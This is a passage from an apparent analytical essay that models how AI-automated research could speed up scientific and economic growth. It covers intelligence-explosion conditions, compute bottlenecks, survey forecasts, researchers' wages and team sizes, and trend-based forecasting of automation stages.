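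Choosing different values for λ and β still assumes that the equation has the right form. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which is between four and five doublings. In the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, research effort doubles 23 times, so their estimate assumes that λ stays the same at levels of effort no one has observed.

Their own paper includes an alternative in which it doesn't, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell. The research that is easiest to divide among many workers may get done first, leaving more and more work that has to happen in sequence. In that case, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to growth instead of multiplying it. They set this version to match λ = 0.75 for small changes in today's effort. But with a hundredfold increase, research is at first about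 32 times as fast under the original equation and only 4.5 times as fast under the logarithmic one.

Even if ideas don't get harder to find, ten million times the research effort raises TFP growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year in the logarithmic version. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this is somewhat more than a tenfold speed-up, but they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. That case is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Growth over the ten years averages about seven times the ordinary rate, which gives about 70 years of progress. If ideas also get harder to find, with β at 2.4, the total drops to just under 40 years.

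The logarithmic formula can't be exactly right either. With these settings, it implies that growth was zero when research effort was about a quarter of today's, as it was a few decades ago, but technology was improving then. The formula is still useful because it shows that two equations that agree about small changes can give 40 or 280 years of progress for the same decade. We can't tell from past data which is closer to the truth, because research effort has never grown this fast. We would learn much more about later hundredfold increases from the first one than from another century of data on human researchers.

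MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that the equation leaves out physical work. Like the optimists in the last section, they expect better experiments, simulations and robots to ease that limit. They add that researchers could get more from existing data, and people could move into running experiments under AI direction until robots took over. This would raise the limits, but perhaps not by enough. If scarce experiments capped the pace of research at 16 times its present rate, as they would in the last section's example with an elasticity of 0.8, fivefold yearly growth in thinking would soon have the same effect as a one-time boost. Even if research reached that pace on the first day, the decade would bring only about 60 years of progress.

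Another of their replies is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply the century of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. This works if progress means knowledge in general, but it fits less well with a calculation in TFP. TFP counts a field's advances only to the extent that they make the economy more productive, so a hundred years of new theorems would add little to it until somebody found a use for them.

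## How to judge whether AI research speeds itself up

The last section took the growth of research effort as given, for example at fivefold a year. That is reasonable for most fields, such as battery research, where progress doesn't add researchers. But in AI research, a better algorithm can let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for the next algorithm.

AI already helps to improve AI, so some feedback exists. It is harder to tell whether that feedback could keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even though the number of people and chips stays the same. Automating all of AI research would not guarantee this, although I. J. Good thought it would. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, even a fully automated laboratory will slow down.

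The idea production function gives the condition. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, A can stand for the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Research effort S then equals A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ ÷ β is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times research capacity doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is about 0.31 for the US economy, well below that threshold. It is about 5 for computer chips, but factories have to make a better chip before it can do any research, while better software can run on chips a company already owns.

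### Just below the threshold and just above it

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the condition with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers improve the software enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers. With 1, 2 and then 4 researchers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Any number of doublings would take no more than 8 months in total. Real progress can't become infinite, so physical limits would end the acceleration at some point.

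Eth and Davidson call the ratio r. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The next table shows what happens close to the threshold if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | First five doublings, in days | Growth in research capacity after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30, 32, 35, 38, 41 | About 450-fold |
| 1.1 | 30, 28, 26, 25, 23 | About 3 million-fold |

After three months, both laboratories would have completed about three doublings, and outsiders could hardly tell them apart. Progress can also continue when r is below 1. Even at 0.7, capacity would grow about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI was improving at roughly that rate in 2025, with the help of extra hardware.

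### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They use Epoch AI's estimates for several fields and add a rougher one of their own for algorithms in general, where efficiency grew by 28% a year and the relevant workforce by about 7%.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
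| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate because these studies leave out some kinds of progress. Better prompts and tools, which improve a model after its main training, might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4.

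The upward adjustments are judgements, and the underlying data are weak. Epoch AI's estimates come from the same study by Erdil and colleagues that often couldn't show that research effort had any effect. If λ is barely detectable in the data, they are little help in judging whether it is larger than β.

Past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments, and they may have found easy improvements each time models reached a new size. Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

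Training a leading model takes months, which could also hold progress back, but better algorithms can make each run shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into 8 months. Developers have to use some of their efficiency gains for shorter runs instead of better models, so retraining is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one.

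### Can researchers replace computing power?

The limit on experiments is more serious. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition changes when research needs both labour and computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find.

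They estimate the elasticity from the labour and computing that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that response gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes.

But an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the models a company is building. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the estimate using the number of these frontier-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, and get an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

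An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, so a frontier-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Researchers' pay stays the same, and the company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing. If we measure computing in raw power, the company is spending a larger share on an input that got cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another. If we measure it in frontier-scale experiments, that input got more expensive, and the growing share suggests that the company can't manage without it.

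The data don't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no yearly figures for research computing. They assume it was always a third of training computing, so the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

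An elasticity slightly below 1 would also matter less than the formal condition suggests. In the earlier example with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.9 capped output at 512 times its starting level. AI research could accelerate for a long time before nearing that limit, although it would eventually slow down. With an elasticity close to zero, it would hit the limit almost immediately.

Better evidence would come from giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. OpenAI asked a similar question, about giving up headcount or computing to keep coding agents, but it concerned losses rather than gains.

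### More tasks or cheaper AI

The estimates of r treat AI progress as one quantity, so they assume that enough weak AI researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading researcher. The paper divides progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks, so doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

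Research capacity has two limits in this model. The first comes from the tasks that only people can do:

greatest research capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, capacity can't exceed 100 times (0.1^(−2)) what the human researchers could do alone. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

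The second limit is the total supply of work. If the company's chips can do as much work as X human researchers, capacity can't exceed L + X. The table shows both limits for a company with 1,000 researchers and σ at 0.5, with a column for each amount of work its AI can do.

| Share of tasks automated | AI equal to 9,000 researchers | AI equal to 90,000 researchers | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
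| 50% | 3,600 | About 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 53,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 10 million |

In the first row, ten times as much AI labour raises capacity by only about a tenth, because people still do the other half of the tasks and limit the pace. In the first column, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. This is why Tadepalli finds efficiency gains essential: with the number of chips fixed, they are the only source of additional AI researchers. Research needs gains in both capability and efficiency to keep accelerating.

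Each kind of progress has its own r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines several estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls, and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, the share of research it automates depends on the horizon and on how the work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a ratio of 3.45.

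To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That isn't the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly about earlier AI development. More usefully, efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

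The capability ratio is probably too high. It measures a task's difficulty only by its length, but the agents that spent days on two unpublished AI questions handled the long engineering work well and failed at judging evidence. A task that takes a researcher ten minutes, such as deciding whether to abandon an idea, may still require a person long after AI can do a week of coding.

The efficiency ratio also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues include the computing power for experiments and find that input grows about threefold a year. With that figure, the ratio drops from 1.07 to 0.84. Apart from this variation, the model leaves out experimental computing, so it can't be used to assess the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. But it also leaves out complete automation and AI with better research judgement than any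 person, both of which could make an explosion more likely.

### How strong the loop is now

These models start from historical rates of progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask a more direct question: how much does a better model add to the research that produces the next one? They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1:

return to research × gain in effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

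The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both are estimated to roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had increased its research effort by about 15%.

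Nobody has measured that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, partly because staff overestimate their gains and partly because labour is only one input to research.

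But the conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention one estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The reported fourfold gain would then be large enough to exceed it. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to around 18%.

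Taken at face value, the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October would also meet the threshold of 15% per point, which requires a gain of about nine times over 16 points. But the poll was informal, and the newer model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would raise the requirement. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, which come to only 2% to 4% per point.

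An average can also hide a recent change. If AI raised research effort to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and then to 4 times over the last six, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 18%, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, although they can't say how fast. One sign is that Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though that measures input rather than results.

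Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so a company would need more chips to benefit from them. Companies do keep buying chips, partly with revenue from better models. This strengthens the loop but also makes it slower and more dependent on investors.

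### Looking for the acceleration in the results

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the models should be improving faster. Epoch AI's figures show the best ECI score rising by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear further acceleration. A straight line on the ECI already means steady exponential improvement in the algorithms and computing behind the models, so an acceleration would make the line steeper. Laboratories' use of AI multiplied during the same period. At OpenAI, for example, agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026.

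Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress in its own work. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no such doubling. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold increase is close to a doubling, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed at Anthropic after October 2025.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI's November figures show that agents' success rates rose between March and October, although a changing mix of tasks may explain part of the rise.

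Cunningham and colleagues' numbers show how large a speed-up the ECI trend might hide. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points a year, and a 4.5-fold yearly increase in the computing used for training runs adds about 10. The total of 17 is close to the observed trend. If AI made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, the ECI would rise by 20 to 21 points a year. Over six months, the extra gain would be less than 2 points, which is easy to miss. If AI doubled the pace, the ECI would rise by about 24 points a year, which would be much harder to miss.

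Slower growth in computing could still hide a doubling in the rate of algorithmic progress, but only if training runs were growing 1.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Outsiders can't rule this out, because companies have published little about the size of their training runs since 2024. Doubling the overall pace of progress is also a demanding test. If Anthropic measured that pace by the ECI, algorithmic progress would have to become about 3.4 times as fast to double it, because AI research doesn't directly speed up the growth in computing.

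One reply to the sceptics is that the effect takes time to appear. A model's score reflects research done months before its release, so most of the growth in agent use since May 2026 could not have helped the models released by September. Another reply is that progress might have slowed without AI, because steady progress in algorithms has needed research inputs that triple every year, and companies can't triple their staff forever. That may well be true, but it would mean that AI has so far maintained the pace of progress rather than raised it.

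Companies have also moved some of their effort to safety, as OpenAI did in 2026. This could explain a pause in the second half of 2026, but not the lack of a bend in 2025.

If the delay explains the steady trend, ECI scores should start to rise faster as companies release models they developed with the agents of late 2026. If growing difficulty explains it, the scores will keep rising by about 15 points a year even as the laboratories use many times more AI.

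## How to trace faster science into the economy

A discovery raises incomes only after someone has turned it into a product and other people have started to use it, so a higher ECI score doesn't make anyone richer by itself. Even after a discovery is in use, the national accounts may miss part of the gain.

### From discovery to GDP

Developing a product can take years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, says that designing one drug takes ten years on average and costs billions of dollars. Much of the gain can also disappear during development. In the study of GitHub developers, those who adopted agents that work alongside them made 109% more commits but only 20% more releases.

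Adoption is often slower still. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by the economist Charles Jones, gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities.

GDP also leaves out much of what people gain. If a cheap drug gives patients ten more healthy years, GDP counts what they pay for it and what they earn in those years, but not the value of being alive. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth.

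These delays differ a lot between products, so the next table uses invented ones. Suppose research now adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, and AI suddenly doubles the number of useful discoveries. In the slow case, a discovery takes five years to become a product, and users adopt it evenly over the next twenty. In the fast case, it becomes a product in two years, and users adopt it over the next five. The table ignores the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

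| Years after the doubling | Gain in GDP, slow case | Gain in GDP, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 10% | About 20% |

After ten years, the gain from the same research speed-up is about nine times as large in the fast economy as in the slow one. If half of the extra discoveries never reached users, all these gains would be half as large.

### How automated research could make growth explode

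If machines can do research, an economy can add researchers by building more machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones warned that the tasks left to people could hold progress back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a later paper by Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), reports that the three also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose machines make everything, including more machines, and output equals A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the number of machines. If a fixed share s of output goes into new machines, K grows at a rate of s × A, so better technology makes the machines multiply faster. The machines also do the research, so having more of them improves the technology.

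Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of machine researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. Eventually each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, so any number of doublings would fit into 40 years. Growth could become very fast before physical limits ended this process.

Erdil and Besiroglu have made the best-known case that explosive growth could happen. They put the chance of it by 2100 at about 50%, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling the AI could prevent it.

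### Why scarce tasks hold growth down

Charles Jones, one of the three economists who described the explosion, now emphasises bottlenecks across the economy, which he calls weak links. His example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Suppose it became free and unlimited, but nobody could use it in place of anything else. People would save the $2 they now spend on software out of every $100 and could buy about 2% more of everything else.

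Jones and Tonetti give a general formula:

output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − share)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The share is the part of GDP that becomes free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how large the economy would be as a multiple of its present size.

| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
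| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in their main simulations, so unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But the formula assumes that the rest of the economy produces no more than before. If the people and equipment that now make software moved to other work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2% to about 4%. For all cognitive work, it would rise from 50% to 125%, although people can't always change jobs so easily.

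Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their simulation, a machine costs the same as a person when it first takes over a task, so the gain comes only later, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

If machines keep improving at their usual pace across the private economy, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

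These results depend on uncertain numbers. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when. Their simulations also depend on a measure of feedback, and growth explodes if that measure is above 1. It comes out at 0.95 for private business, which implies that growth would climb very slowly to 19% a year. At 0.90, growth would climb to only 9%.

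Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner.

Weak links may delay AI's benefits but not its dangers. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that someone could do great harm by using AI to damage a single essential link, such as the financial system.

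### Acemoglu's lower estimates

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. Agrawal and colleagues quote his upper limits for AI's total effect over ten years as 0.55% for TFP and 0.90% for GDP. Karger and colleagues put his estimate at about 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

Estimates of this kind multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the costs it saves there. For example, if AI cut costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 0.7% in total, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. The result depends heavily on these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 extra points.

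Acemoglu leaves out any large effect of AI on science because he thinks such advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". We therefore can't use his estimate to predict what would happen if research did speed up greatly.

Charles Jones includes automated research and still gets slow growth at first, so economists and AI optimists disagree about more than science. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between them to weak links. The two camps differ most in their assumptions about how soon AI and robots will be able to do nearly every essential task, in research and in the rest of the economy. If the last few tasks take many decades, growth can stay modest even with brilliant AI scientists.

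### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues tested how widely economists share this caution in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public, according to the institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

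Respondents first forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, then how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI is as cheap and reliable as people and better than them at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers cut years of research to months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

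| Group | Late 2040s, as expected | Late 2020s, rapid AI progress | Late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is far from explosive growth. Economists expected TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, which would raise it by 28% in ten years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it rises about 50-fold in a decade.

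The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. But they were far from certain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so more evidence of AI's ability, such as another famous proof, might do little to bring economists' growth forecasts together. Cunningham, by contrast, has argued that forecasters differ mainly about how capable AI will become.

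The survey's final sample included 121 of the 4,866 experts invited, so people with an unusual interest in AI may be overrepresented. The survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in mathematics and coding, so respondents might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance.

### What the productivity figures show

US TFP grew by just under 1% a year over the five years to 2025, according to the baseline that Karger and colleagues use. That is about half the average after the Second World War. The Congressional Budget Office projects similar growth ahead, at about 0.8% a year for 2025 to 2029 and 1.1% for the late 2040s.

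Some researchers link AI to changes in particular jobs, such as falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. But Karger and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

We would expect this even if AI were already helping a little. If yearly TFP growth varies randomly by about 1 percentage point, a five-year average would still vary by about 0.45 points. The economists in the survey expected TFP growth to be only about 0.2 points higher by 2030, so even if they are right, the increase might not be detectable in the data.

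Faster GDP growth wouldn't prove that AI had made firms more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never do anything useful.

### What researchers could earn at each stage

In Benjamin Jones's model of research, demand for researchers can rise while AI only speeds up their work. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI at first costs as much as people do, so half of the budget goes to people. If AI becomes 100 times as cost-effective at those tasks, people's share rises to 91%, because the laboratory can get all the AI work it needs for very little money.

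In the model, hiring doesn't affect pay, so the laboratory uses this money to hire more researchers. If suitable people are scarce, their pay will probably rise instead.

AI that takes over more tasks has the opposite effect. If it could do 90% of the tasks at the same hundredfold advantage, people would get 53% of the budget. That is a large share for a tenth of the tasks, but many of today's researchers may not be able to do the remaining tasks. Someone who is good at choosing questions could earn more, while someone who mostly cleans data could lose their job.

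For routine work, the cost of running AI becomes a ceiling on pay. At the rates in the study by Chen and colleagues, $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, a job that takes an agent ten hours and a researcher one costs $40 with the agent, plus the time someone spends checking it, so a researcher who wants $150 won't get the job. If the cost of running AI falls fourfold in a year, the ceiling drops from $40 to $10, before checking. But AI labour isn't always this cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026.

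Parity wouldn't push every researcher's pay down to that ceiling, because people could still be better than AI at some tasks. Charles Jones (2025) expects weak links to keep wages high "at least for a while", citing radiologists as an example. After supremacy, no such tasks would remain, so the price of AI would limit what anyone could earn from research, unless customers preferred to pay a human.

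### Teams that grow and then shrink

AI could also change how many people work in each laboratory. Johan Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026) models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and team members who carry out the work. AI makes that work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a growing share. Team size therefore rises at first and may later fall.

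If AI can eventually do all of the members' tasks, the peak comes when it does this share of them:

share at the peak = (b − r) ÷ [b × (1 − r)]

Here b is the weight of the members' work in the laboratory's output, and r is the cost of AI relative to a person. In Fourie's main example, b is 0.6 and r is 0.1, so the peak comes at about 93%. The table shows the resulting path as multiples of the starting level.

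| Share of members' tasks AI does | Work the laboratory does | Team members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

A team could grow more than sixfold and then quickly shrink until only its leader remained. Rising employment would therefore be weak evidence that researchers' jobs were safe.

The growth phase also requires the laboratory to raise its spending, to about 15 times the starting level at the peak. Under the same assumptions, a team with a fixed grant shrinks from the beginning, by 9% when AI does half of the tasks and by almost half when it does 90%. So Fourie's path may be better suited to a company that can sell the additional discoveries than to a university department with a fixed budget.

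Fourie estimates the date of the peak by combining METR's time horizons with assumptions about how long research tasks take. If laboratories adopted AI as soon as it could do the work, the median date would be early 2027. With a delay of six months to two years, it would be mid-2028. Together, the 90% ranges for the two cases run from 2026 to 2030. But if adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of tasks, there is only about a 50% chance of any peak.

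These dates apply only to research that software could take over completely. Algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science come closest to that. Laboratory sciences with many physical tasks may never peak in this model, because they keep needing people. Time horizons are also weak evidence about open-ended research, so the dates are much less reliable than the general shape.

Fourie has found no effect so far. He followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025, and the number of authors changed no differently in the fields where AI should matter most than in other fields. This result doesn't count against the model, because few researchers used coding agents before late 2025. Fourie plans to repeat the test with data through the end of 2029.

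### Who gets the gains

In Jones and Tonetti's model, who gets the income depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, all income goes to the machines' owners. If some essential tasks always need people, the owners' share eventually falls towards zero, because machine work becomes so abundant that it is nearly worthless. At the usual pace of automation, growth would look almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth which one was coming.

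The surveyed economists forecast that, under rapid progress, the richest 10% of US households would hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues also cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI strengthens the leading firms and concentrates profits in the richest countries. Charles Jones is more hopeful because an economy transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute, though he admits that the transition could be hard.

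The owners of computing power decide which questions AI works on, and they have the most reason to choose questions whose answers they can sell. A company can patent a drug or keep a better training method secret, but it can't charge people for using a published theorem. Private AI research may therefore neglect work that would benefit everyone a little.

The fields that gain first from AI may not be the ones that matter most for living standards. In Fourie's model, the first to gain are mathematics and theoretical computer science. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in biology, where data are plentiful, than in the parts of physics where surprising observations are rare.

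This suggests that public funders should spend more on what AI leaves scarce, such as experiments, clinical trials and shared data. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise training scientists to use AI and reorganising how they work. In the survey, economists expected a federal programme of about $120 billion a year for AI research and infrastructure to add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, the same as they expected from retraining workers who lose their jobs.

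Funders also have a reason to keep paying people to do some work that AI could do more cheaply. Fourie notes that junior researchers may learn judgement by running experiments and writing code. If AI does all of that, universities may eventually run out of people who can lead a laboratory.

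## How to forecast when each stage arrives

Universities and funders need some idea of when each stage will arrive to prepare for these changes. They can make a usable forecast by choosing one stage in one field, picking an indicator with a measured record and extending its trend. They then need to allow for the gap between the indicator and the stage, and state a probability rather than a single date.

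The hardest part is usually estimating the gap between what AI can do now and what the stage requires. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's time horizons to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, which they expected to double about every 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland guessed ten years. If the trend simply continued, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's level after ten doublings, at the end of 2028, and Lifland's after about sixteen, in 2031. Lifland's range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, so better data on the trend would not have narrowed the forecast much.

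By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers, because they are less uncertain about the speed-up that full automation would bring.

### A worked example

Suppose the stage is parity in AI research and the indicator is OpenAI's estimate of how often agents finish four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. A success rate can't go above 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds, or successes per failure. The odds rose from 0.15 to 0.54, which is growth of about 20% a month.

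| Success rate | Odds keep growing at this pace | Odds grow half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| 80% | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 90% | January 2028 | May 2029 |

The slower column allows for the possibility that researchers got better at picking tasks that agents can do. With only two data points, we can't tell which column is more accurate.

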